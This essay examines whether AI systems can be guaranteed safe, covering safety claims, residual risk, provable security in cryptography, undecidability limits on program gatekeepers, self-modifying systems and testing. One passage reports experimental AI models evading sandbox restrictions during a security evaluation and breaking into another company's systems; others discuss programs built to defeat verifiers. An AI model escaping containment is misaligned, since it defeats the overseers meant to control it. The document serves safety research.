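# Can an AI design be guaranteed safe? Proof, bounded risk and the choice of a safety target

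## What it means to guarantee that an AI is safe

A safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper limit on the probability that the system will cause a specified kind of harm, supported by a proof or valid statistical inference from listed assumptions. Engineers work to such limits for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but nobody can yet do the same for the behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that present methods do not allow strong assurance about them.

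Researchers disagree about whether an AI can ever be guaranteed safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show quantitative evidence of safety, which testing alone cannot supply. They compare this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The world may be too complicated for any model of it to support such a guarantee, but they reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and an explicit model at least lets others check those beliefs. HotNews.ro, in *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, relays an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly fear their most advanced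 models may never be safe enough to release, though some researchers expect to solve the technical problems eventually.

The disagreement over whether an AI can be guaranteed safe is partly about words. "Guaranteed safe" can mean that harm is impossible, or that harm is improbable if certain assumptions hold. People who accept the second meaning often end up defending the first.

### The parts of a safety claim

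In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that plans and issues commands on its own, to maintain its computers. The agent does 1,000,000 tasks a year, such as installing updates, clearing full disks and checking that backups ran. The harmful event is the permanent loss of patient records, so deleting a record that staff can restore from a backup does not count.

"The agent is safe" leaves out nearly everything that the hospital's managers need to know. A usable safety claim has seven parts.

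| Part | What it settles | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| System | What the claim covers | This version of the agent, with its tools, permissions and safeguards |
| Environment | Where the system works | The hospital's own computers, users and backup arrangements |
| Harmful event | What counts as failure | Irrecoverable loss of patient records |
| Period | How long the claim runs | One year, or 1,000,000 tasks |
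| Probability | The highest chance of the event that the claim allows | A maximum that the hospital has to choose |
| Confidence | How reliable the method behind the figure is | For example 95%, for a bound that comes from tests |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the rest to follow | For example, that nobody widens the agent's permissions |

Changing any part of a claim produces a different claim, which needs its own evidence. If the vendor swaps in a new model in March, last year's claim does not cover it. The claim in the table also does not cover an agent that leaks records to an outsider, because a leak is a different event. The period matters because a tiny chance per task can add up to a large chance per year.

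The probability describes the agent's behaviour and the confidence level describes the statistical method, though readers often confuse the two. If a method has a 95% confidence level, at least 95% of the bounds it produces will be true in the long run. The hospital cannot tell from these figures alone whether its own bound is false.

### From "never" to "low risk"

An absolute safety claim for the agent would be "The agent will never cause irrecoverable loss of patient records." This claim puts the probability of such a loss at zero and depends on no assumption that could fail. Standards bodies do not use the word "safe" in this way. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, treats absolute safety as an ideal and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. It also advises against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where it adds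 nothing, because readers are likely to take it as an assurance that there is no risk. For example, it recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

A proof supports a narrower claim: "If the operating system enforces its file permissions as documented, no command from the agent can delete anything in the backup store." Such claims come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The guarantee here depends on the permissions working as documented, and the proof doesn't show how likely a deletion is if they don't. The claim also leaves out other harms the hospital cares about. For example, an agent could quietly corrupt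 records for months, until the last good backup has expired, without deleting anything from the backup store.

Tests support a statistical bound, such as "With 95% confidence, the agent causes such a loss in fewer than one task in 100,000, provided that next year's tasks resemble the ones in the test." (The figure is a placeholder.) Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They write that one may then conclude that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. But a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the test supports the bound at only about 63% confidence. The bound may also no longer apply if conditions change, for example if human drivers grow used to such cars and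 start to drive more aggressively around them.

The last kind of claim is a qualitative judgement, such as "The risk that the agent destroys patient records is low." This may be an expert's honest opinion, and sometimes nothing better is available. But two managers could both agree with it even if one takes it to mean a loss every ten years and the other a loss every ten thousand years. It is not a guarantee, because it is not derived from stated assumptions.

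Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for designs that combine a specification with a world model and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to that model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of result from the verifier. The strongest is a proof that covers every input. The next is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The weakest of these is an estimate of such a bound that approaches the right value with more computation, because knowing that it will eventually converge doesn't show how far off the current estimate is.

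A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification. It is complete if it approves every system that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, because a procedure that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Soundness matters more for safety, since an unsound verifier may approve an agent that destroys records, while an incomplete one only rejects some harmless agents. For programs in general, no verifier can be sound and complete and also always reach an answer, because whether a program meets its specification is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in every case.

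### Residual risk, chance and ignorance

Some risk will remain after the hospital has put all its safeguards in place. Engineers call this residual risk, which includes both the probability and the severity of harm. Severity matters because the hospital's harmful event could be the loss of one patient's file or of the whole archive. According to ISO/IEC, every product has some residual risk, and the designer's task is to reduce it to a level that people accept in the given context, based on society's current values.

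Residual risk also depends on whose safeguards are counted. Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after both the designer's and the user's measures. The vendor of the hospital's agent can block dangerous commands, but only the hospital can keep a backup of its records on a disk that the agent cannot reach. If the vendor assumes such a disk when calculating its risk figure and the hospital never buys one, the real risk is higher than the figure.

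Behind any such figure lie two sorts of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe aleatory uncertainty, or chance, as a property of the structure under study, and epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, as a property of the person who studies it. More data reduces ignorance and leaves chance as it was. Their simplest example is a structure that fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength varies around a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, load varies around a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 4, and both follow the normal distribution. The probability of failure is then

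Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. All of this is chance. But the analyst had to estimate those means and deviations, and may have them wrong. With a mean strength of 45, the same formula gives about 0.010; with 55, about 0.0006. A modest error about one input can make the true probability nearly four times as high as the analyst's answer, or less than a quarter of it, and the single figure 0.0027 shows none of this.

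The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convenience. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it and aleatory if not. A US National Academies panel that reviewed methods for estimating earthquake hazard also agreed that the classification depends on the model in use.

The distinction still matters in practice for the hospital. Whether a disk fails on the same night as a botched update is, for most purposes, chance. But the agent might also have a flaw that makes it wipe a disk whenever two backup jobs share a name. It either has this flaw or doesn't, and nobody has checked. Bad luck with disks tends to average out over a million tasks, while the flaw, if it exists, is present in every task and at every other hospital that runs the same version.

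### What "provably secure" meant in cryptography

Cryptographers have long experience with guarantees that people overestimated. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, introduced a function for signing and encrypting messages. Anyone can compute it from a public number *n*, but reversing it is supposed to require the two secret primes whose product is *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who can reverse the function can also find those primes.

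The proof is short. The function essentially squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by *n*, so reversing it means finding a square root of that remainder. Suppose an attacker has a method for doing this. The attacker picks a random number *k*, squares it, and gives the method only the remainder. The remainder has four square roots, and nothing in it reveals which of them was *k*, so half the time the method returns a root other than *k* or −*k*. The difference between that root and *k* then shares exactly one of the secret primes with *n*. For example, if *n* = 77 and *k* = 10, the square, 100, leaves a remainder of 23, whose square roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so reveals the two primes, 7 and 11. On average, this takes two tries. Rabin showed that even a method that works on one case in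 a thousand would be enough, though it would take roughly a thousand times as much computation.

Breaking the function is therefore as hard as factoring *n*. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and Rabin said that his result held "on the assumption that factoring is hard". People often left out this condition later, when "provably secure" became a goal for designers and sometimes a selling point. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Rabin's system to warn AI researchers against the phrase, in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

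The unproven hardness of factoring was only one of his reasons. A security proof also assumes a formal model of what an attacker can do, and real attackers may do more. Soon after Rabin's report, the cryptographer Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could trick the owner of the secret primes into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's argument shows why this is damaging. The owner now serves as the root-finding method, so the attacker can work out the primes from the answers. Other attackers measure the power a computer draws while it decrypts, which most security proofs leave out. Proofs can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme, and the proof turned out to contain an error.

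A proof can also be about the wrong system. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, give Bluetooth pairing as an example. When two devices pair, each sends the other the two coordinates of a point on a curve. In one mode, the owner then checks that both screens show the same six digits. In 2009 Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure, but in his version the digits depended on both coordinates of each point, while in the Bluetooth standard they depended on only one. Nine years later Biham and Neumann altered the other coordinate in transit. The digits still matched, and in a quarter of cases both devices settled on a key that the attacker knew.

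Muehlhauser applied this lesson to AI. He argued that there are no "zero-risk solutions", because no one can be completely certain that a formal specification captures everything people care about or that a complex proof is free of error. He expected specification to be harder for AI than for encryption, because specifying good conduct in general requires settling philosophical questions. He still thought that proofs give more precision than any other method and work well alongside testing. Koblitz and Menezes agree that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack, but they would rather call them arguments, since people are more willing to question an argument.

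The comparison with encryption can apply even to a maintenance program, because a capable agent can behave like a malicious opponent without being instructed to attack. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* reports that in July 2026 experimental OpenAI models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them during a security evaluation and broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. The article adds that no proof guarantees that a sufficiently resourceful AI will respect every restriction.

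AI is meanwhile making proofs faster to produce. *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times report by Metz, describes companies that train AI systems to verify software in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The companies hope to do in hours or days what takes human experts years. Automatic checking of each step should make errors like the one in the 2007 signature proof much rarer. It would not have prevented the Bluetooth problem, because the devices ran something other than what the proof described. Someone still has to write the specification, as Metz notes, and designers cannot foresee everything that will happen once people use the software.

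Anyone making or judging a safety claim about an AI system therefore needs to know which certainties no amount of design effort can provide, and what a developer can offer instead.

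## Why no checker can certify every safe program

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, sketched a proof that nobody can ever prove an AI safe, or "friendly", as people then called an AI that would not harm humans. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, the sketch turned out not to be solid. A reader's comment below that essay reconstructs the argument. A proof that a design is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and the argument was that, for similar reasons, nobody could prove a design powerful. The commenter replies that a safety proof can assume the AI is powerful and show that it is then safe.

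A related paper from the same year, Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), showed that Gödel's theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. Legg took this as a limit on the mathematical study of intelligent systems in general. But the result is about how well an algorithm predicts and leaves open whether someone could prove a given system harmless. The theorems that bear directly on safety come from the theory of computation.

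### A script that is safe only if a puzzle has no solution

Some programs halt and others run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine which will happen in every case. Suppose that such a program, D, exists. Given any program and any input, D always stops and correctly reports whether that program halts on that input. A programmer could then write another program, G, which takes the code of a program and uses D to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own code. G then does the opposite, running for ever if D reports that the program halts and halting if D reports that it runs for ever. When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what D reports about it. D is therefore wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

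The same problem arises for safety. Suppose that the hospital's agent writes a short program, or script, for each job, and that a gatekeeper program decides from the code whether the script may run. The only rule is that no script may ever erase the backup store. Take any program M and any input w, and consider this script:

1. Run M on w, without touching anything else.
2. If M finishes, erase the backup store.

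The script is safe exactly when M never halts on w. For example, if M searches for a solution to a puzzle, the script is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that judged every script correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to derive limits on containing an AI. A containment procedure that must determine in advance whether any given program will do harm must also determine whether programs halt.

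Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether this short, readable program is safe.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from particular forbidden operations to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. To prove this, suppose that a program that never produces output lacks the property, and choose some program q that has it. Then write a program that first runs M on w and afterwards behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts on w, so deciding the property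 would again solve the halting problem. (If the program with no output has the property, choose a q that lacks it.) The theorem does not apply to properties of the code itself, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. For example, an algorithm can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states.

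### What finite evidence can confirm

A gatekeeper that cannot decide every case might still eventually approve every safe script, even if it searches for ever when a script is unsafe. Pérez-Acle calls a class of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually approves every member and never approves anything else. This is the same as requiring every member to have a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He applies the idea to three rules.

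| Rule | Can a machine confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program performs the forbidden operation, anyone can verify this by running it for the number of steps it takes to do so. No procedure can confirm every safe program. A program that searches for a puzzle's solution and performs the forbidden operation when it finds one is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A procedure that confirmed every safe program would therefore confirm every unsolvable puzzle as unsolvable. If someone ran it alongside a search for the solution, one of the two would always finish, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

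A program follows the confidentiality rule if it publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, regardless of timing. A program that publishes the bit only after solving a puzzle complies exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a machine cannot confirm compliance in every case. A machine also cannot confirm every leak. Suppose a program publishes 0 immediately if the bit is 0, but only after solving the puzzle if the bit is 1. If the puzzle has no solution, the program leaks the bit, because it publishes 0 in one case and never publishes anything in the other. But someone watching the second case cannot tell whether the program is merely slow.

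A requirement to answer every request raises a similar problem. A program could respond to request number *n* by working on a puzzle for *n* steps. If it hangs when it has found a solution and answers otherwise, it answers every request only if the puzzle has no solution. Another program might try to solve the puzzle before answering anything. If the puzzle has no solution, this program never answers, but waiting for any finite time can't prove that it never will.

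Pérez-Acle proves that these cases follow from one principle. A machine can confirm that programs follow a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of what a program has done can establish for good that it complies. He therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does. For the hospital, "the script writes to the audit log before it changes any file" is such a requirement, because one log entry settles it for good. "The script never erases the backups" does not qualify, because the script could still erase them after any finite record ends.

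Any sound gatekeeper must also fail to approve infinitely many safe programs. One of them is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code. It searches for a certificate that would make the gatekeeper approve the program itself, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and be unsafe, so a sound gatekeeper cannot accept one. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but never approved. Pérez-Acle also cites Panigrahy and Sharan, who derive limits on reasoning systems that are both accurate and trusted, even when those systems may decline to answer.

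### Time limits

Real computers usually stop a program that runs for too long. A limit of T steps makes all three rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the script for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and check whether it breaks a rule. For the duty to answer, the number of requests must also be fixed.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always give the right answer much sooner than the sandbox by reading a script's code. Given any checker that always gives a verdict on whether a script performs the forbidden operation within T steps, a programmer can write a script that runs the checker on the script's own code. The script then performs the operation if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that leaves the script enough time to act is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must spend about as long on this script as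 the sandbox would, up to a constant factor on standard models of a computer.

The limited memory of real computers doesn't help much either. A program with *m* bits of memory, including its place in the code, has at most 2^*m* states. If it has not misbehaved after 2^*m* steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will never misbehave. But a program with only 34 bytes of memory can have more states than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

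### What a gatekeeper can still do

The hospital does not need a verdict on every possible script. It needs the gatekeeper to admit the scripts that the agent's work requires and to admit nothing unsafe. Pérez-Acle writes this as

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where O contains the scripts that the gatekeeper must admit, A the scripts that it does admit, and P all the safe ones. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. For example, the hospital could require the agent to build its scripts for updates, disk space and backup checks from fixed templates, none of which contains a command that can reach the backup store. The gatekeeper then only has to recognise the templates. If the hospital insisted that every safe script must get through, O would equal P, and no such gatekeeper could exist.

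Several working systems follow this pattern. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier admits an extension program only if it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, each program arrives with a proof that the receiving computer checks. But a crude list can reject many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle classified every machine with three, four or five states in a simple model. A list that admits only machines without the forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

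Pérez-Acle also tested how often ordinary programs cause difficulties. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers (memory cells that each hold one number), with 200,000 programs at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. A bounded test ran each program for a fixed number of steps, between 4 and 4,096, and passed it if it had not broken the rule by then. He established the true answer from firm evidence, such as the program halting, returning to an earlier state or containing no forbidden instruction. The error counts exclude programs he could not settle.

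Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those misbehaved within the first few steps. The share of unsafe programs that the test wrongly passed depended on the time limit:

| Steps allowed | Unsafe programs of 24 instructions wrongly passed |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

The test missed two programs across all lengths when run for 64 steps, and none when run for 128 or more. For programs of 4 instructions, it missed none even at 8 steps, so longer programs need longer tests.

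Allowing the confidentiality test more steps did not eliminate its errors. At every limit from 64 steps up, it wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle examined the 5,434 programs that it wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps. All of them published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stopped, one run was ahead of the other, and the test counted the difference as a leak.

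These rates probably understate the problem for an AI agent. Random instructions are unlike the scripts that an agent writes, and the programs that Pérez-Acle left out may include some of the hardest cases. The results were very different when he tested eight gatekeepers at eight time limits, each against a program written to defeat it. The program ran the gatekeeper on its own code and did the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole time limit was right every time. The other seven always failed, including one that simulated half of the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. The Goldbach program passed every bounded test up to a million steps.

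### Programs that a verifier can handle

These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Programmers usually have a reason to expect their program to work, and they can often turn this reason into a proof that a machine can check. If a script copies ten named files to a second disk and then stops, a verifier can check its few instructions and prove that it never touches the backups. This argument is weaker for a frontier model, because its developers train it instead of writing out its behaviour, and often do not know why it does what it does.

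Developers can also accept a verifier that is sound but incomplete. Incompleteness may matter little for a maintenance agent, because if the verifier rejects a harmless script, the agent can write a simpler one. When Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions on a small version of his machine, his sound methods determined whether 98.2% of them were safe, with no errors. For confidentiality, the methods settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he knew.

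Another option is to restrict the AI's design. In 2025 Melo and colleagues proposed building AI systems only from machines that always halt. According to Gumbau Mezquita, who disputes the proposal, their argument is that one can in principle exhaustively check any machine that always halts and has a finite domain.

The finite domain is essential because halting alone is not enough. Suppose a script takes a number *n*, works on a puzzle for *n* steps, erases the backups if it has found the solution by then, and stops. It halts on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if the puzzle has no solution. Pérez-Acle says that Melo and colleagues study designs with inputs of a fixed length. Such a design has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could test it on all of them, given enough time.

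Gumbau Mezquita objects that this only works for one fixed machine at a time. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether the property holds on all possible finite computers. He thinks an AI needs a guarantee that covers all of these computers, because it may turn itself into any of them. But the hospital has particular computers, and it can forbid the agent to change its own code. Even for a system that may grow, the theorem does not rule out proving that a particular property holds at every size.

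### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main argument is about an AI that rewrites itself. He represents self-modification as an update rule, a computable procedure that turns each version's code into the next version's. He assumes that what the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and that the rule turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a system that never answers is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update. Under these conditions, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

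He then goes much further, arguing that even if the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He regards such a system as a narrow AI, no longer a general one.

A small example shows that this conclusion does not follow. Let each version of the system be a function *f* on the whole numbers, and call a version safe if it gives an answer for every input. The update rule first computes *f*(0). If the result is even, the next version is *f* + 2. Otherwise, the next version never answers. This rule meets the conditions of the theorem. For example, it turns the safe function that always answers 1 into one that never answers.

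If the system starts with the function that always answers 0, the next versions always answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on. The system never stops changing, but a short proof by induction shows that every future version is safe. We can also predict the effect of the next update on any safe version, whatever the starting point. A safe version always gives an answer for input 0, so we can compute *f*(0) and check whether the result is even. The theorem holds for this rule only because an algorithm for all programs would also have to handle programs that may never answer.

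Gumbau Mezquita's theorem therefore rules out a universal method for approving updates, but not a proof that one particular successor, or even a whole chain of successors, is safe. A developer can restrict the AI to kinds of update that provably preserve safety, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply when updates are restricted in this way. Without such a restriction, each new version needs its own proof.

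Developers also have a reason to prefer proofs to probable safety when an AI will modify itself many times. Michael Wilson, a developer, argued on a mailing list about general AI that probabilistic methods have trouble keeping an AI safe through repeated self-modification, because uncorrected flaws may shift the AI's goals away from what people want. For example, if each update independently had a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that 100 updates would all preserve it would be about 37%.

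Gumbau Mezquita also considers schemes that approve a system solely because it behaves well on a finite set of inputs. For any such scheme, he constructs a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a serious limit on testing, but it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code, because the code can reveal what the system does on untested inputs.

He also argues that an AI supervisor cannot solve the problem, because anything able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. However, a small proof checker can check a proof about a much more complicated program if someone else finds the proof, because checking it does not require the intelligence that went into finding it.

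### When checking is possible but slow

For a finite system the difficulty is often the time that checking takes. Many neural networks consist of units that compute ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are 0 or 1, such units can carry out logical operations:

- NOT *x* is 1 − *x*.
- *x* AND *y* is ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1).

A network can therefore represent any logical formula, with an output of 1 when the formula is true. If 1 is the forbidden output, finding an input that produces it means finding values that make the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check and that a fast method for finding solutions would give fast methods for many other problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. If they are right, no verifier can be fast on every ReLU network, although verifiers do work on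 some real ones.

In the preprint *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) uses a similar construction to argue that alignment through machine learning is impossible. Yao defines a system's error rate as the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely, and turns a logical formula into a system with *m*-bit inputs that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs. Otherwise, its error rate is at least 2^−*m*. For any tolerance smaller than 2^−*m*, checking whether the error rate is within the tolerance is therefore as hard as checking whether a formula is always true. That problem is coNP-complete, which makes it about as hard as the NP-complete problems.

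Yao then claims that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which people might demand in aviation or medicine, falls within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the region shrinks as systems become more complex. At *m* = 30 the limit 2^−*m* is about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below 10⁻⁹, so the proof does not cover this tolerance when *m* is 30 or more. For *m* up to 29 the proof does cover it, but then there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. Exact verification at this tolerance may still be hard for larger systems, but this argument does not establish it.

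Another of Yao's proofs has a similar gap. It is meant to show that networks that are safe by a required margin have measure zero among all possible parameter settings, so that a random choice would never find one. Yao assumes that the safety margin changes continuously with the parameters, but claims that an arbitrarily small change can always push a safe network below the required margin. This is false for a network whose margin is larger than required. By continuity, all networks close enough to it are also safe, and they fill a region with positive volume. Yao's experiment found that 0.372% of 50,000 random linear policies had a hazard probability below 0.01. This is a looser standard of safety, but the result doesn't support the claim that the share is zero.

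Yao also defends the focus on worst cases, arguing that a capable AI with bad goals would look for the rare situations in which safeguards fail, so good average performance is little reassurance. This is a reasonable concern when the AI writes the programs that the verifier has to judge, as the hospital's agent does. Pérez-Acle's experiments show how badly fast gatekeepers can do against programs written to defeat them. But all the gatekeepers that failed in those experiments gave a verdict on every program. If a sound verifier can decline to answer, the agent could still write scripts that take a long time to check or get no verdict, but it could not get an unsafe script approved, provided that the hospital's computers behave as the verifier assumes.

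## Why a finite designer cannot be certain about an open world

Even with a gatekeeper that judged every script correctly, the hospital's agent could still lose patient records. A gatekeeper works out what a script does on computers that behave as documented, but the records are on physical disks in a building full of people. A cleaner may unplug a server, or a faulty disk may report that it has saved a file when it hasn't. To rule out any loss, the designers would have to be certain about everything outside the program that could affect the records.

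### What a model leaves out

A model of the world has to be smaller than the world, because the computer that holds the model is part of the world. Even 300 yes-or-no facts, such as whether each of 300 machines is running, have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than anyone could list. A practical model therefore treats many different situations as the same.

This does no harm if those situations are alike in the ways that matter. But suppose the hospital's model records only whether each backup job finished. It then represents a readable backup and one whose encryption key is lost as the same state. Deleting the original file destroys the record only in the second case, and no proof based on this model can distinguish the two.

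A short proof can sometimes cover a huge number of states. If a script contains no command that can write to the backup disk, one argument covers all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of running machines. Choosing which variables to model is harder. *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Seshia and colleagues, who write that it may be impossible to identify every feature of the environment that a model must include. The hospital can add encryption keys to its model only because someone thought of them.

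Designers could instead use a cautious model that lets the environment do anything conceivable. Seshia and colleagues warn that this is likely to cause so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. In the extreme case, the model's environment could wipe every disk after even the most harmless command, so the agent would fail whatever it did. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume that some events won't happen, and designers cannot establish that by mathematics alone.

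### Intentions, actions and consequences

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) argues that writers on AI safety often fail to separate what an agent intends, what it does and what happens as a result. He describes an agent as a system that alternately receives inputs and produces outputs, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable input-output histories. Verification means determining whether the agent always keeps to that set, while validation means determining whether keeping to it leads to good results.

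Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that verifies every possible agent, but Jilk describes a filter at the agent's output that could avoid this problem. The filter would compare each proposed action with the rules and replace any action that breaks them. If a computer can apply the rules, the filter might be simple enough for people to prove correct by hand, and it would not have to change whenever the agent learned something.

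Someone still has to write rules that lead to good results. Jilk argues that this means working backwards from consequences to actions, which requires a model of the world. Physics and chemistry are incomplete, and even where scientists know the laws, they can often predict only a short way ahead because small differences grow quickly, as in the motion of three bodies under gravity. If the agent deals with people, the model also needs psychology and sociology, which are much less successful than physics. Jilk concludes that nobody can validate in advance that an agent's actions will have only good outcomes in the physical world. He notes that AI developers will probably use microprocessors, whose validation did not ensure that people would build only good AI with them.

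Verifying only the part of the agent that makes decisions is a shortcut that can fail, and Jilk gives an extreme example. Suppose an agent contains a component with two possible outputs, G for "choose a good action" and B for "choose a bad action", and its developers build it so that it always outputs G. They can easily prove that this component always chooses well. But this doesn't show that the agent will act well, because the rest of the system determines what the agent does in response to G.

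Real proposals are more substantial than this. In 2013 Fisher and colleagues proposed verifying a decision component that reasons about beliefs, goals and actions in logical form, while other components handle perception and movement. Jilk objects that this verifies intentions but leaves actions to be dealt with elsewhere. Even the rule "never kill a human" requires a definition of killing. A list of methods would never be complete, and "do not cause a death" would require a definition of "cause". The hospital would have similar trouble with "never destroy a record". An agent could avoid every deletion command on a list and still overwrite the key needed to read the archive.

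Jilk objects to what he calls "language of certainty" about general AI, meaning AI that can operate in any environment. He accepts that the same methods may be useful in narrow domains and may give some confidence that one approach to general AI is safer than another. A hospital's server room is much closer to a narrow domain than to the whole world.

### What a clean record can show

Testing seems to avoid the need for a model, because testers can simply watch what happens. A rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century shows how far this can go. Suppose that the agent has the same unknown chance *p* of completing each task without losing a record, and that before any tests every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *n* tasks without a loss, the probability that the next one also succeeds is

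∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* / ∫₀¹ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is about 92% after 10 tasks and about 99.9999% after a million, but it never reaches 100%. The same method gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) that the next *m* tasks will all succeed. After one clean year of a million tasks, the hospital would have only about a 50% chance of a second. The probability that the agent will never fail, however long it runs, is zero after any finite record.

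That last result depends on the starting assumption, which gives no weight to the possibility that *p* is exactly 1. Suppose the hospital instead starts with a 50% belief that the agent never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over all values of *p*. If the agent can fail, the average chance of a clean record over *n* tasks is 1/(*n* + 1). After such a record, the probability that the agent never fails is therefore

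1 / (1 + 1/(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's formula again, applied to all future tasks. The hospital's belief approaches certainty as the number of tasks grows, but it cannot reach certainty after any finite number.

These calculations also assume that the agent's chance of success stays the same, which past results cannot establish. The hypothesis that the agent never destroys a record and the hypothesis that it destroys its first record on task 1,000,001 both predict a million clean tasks. Observing those tasks therefore does not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses.

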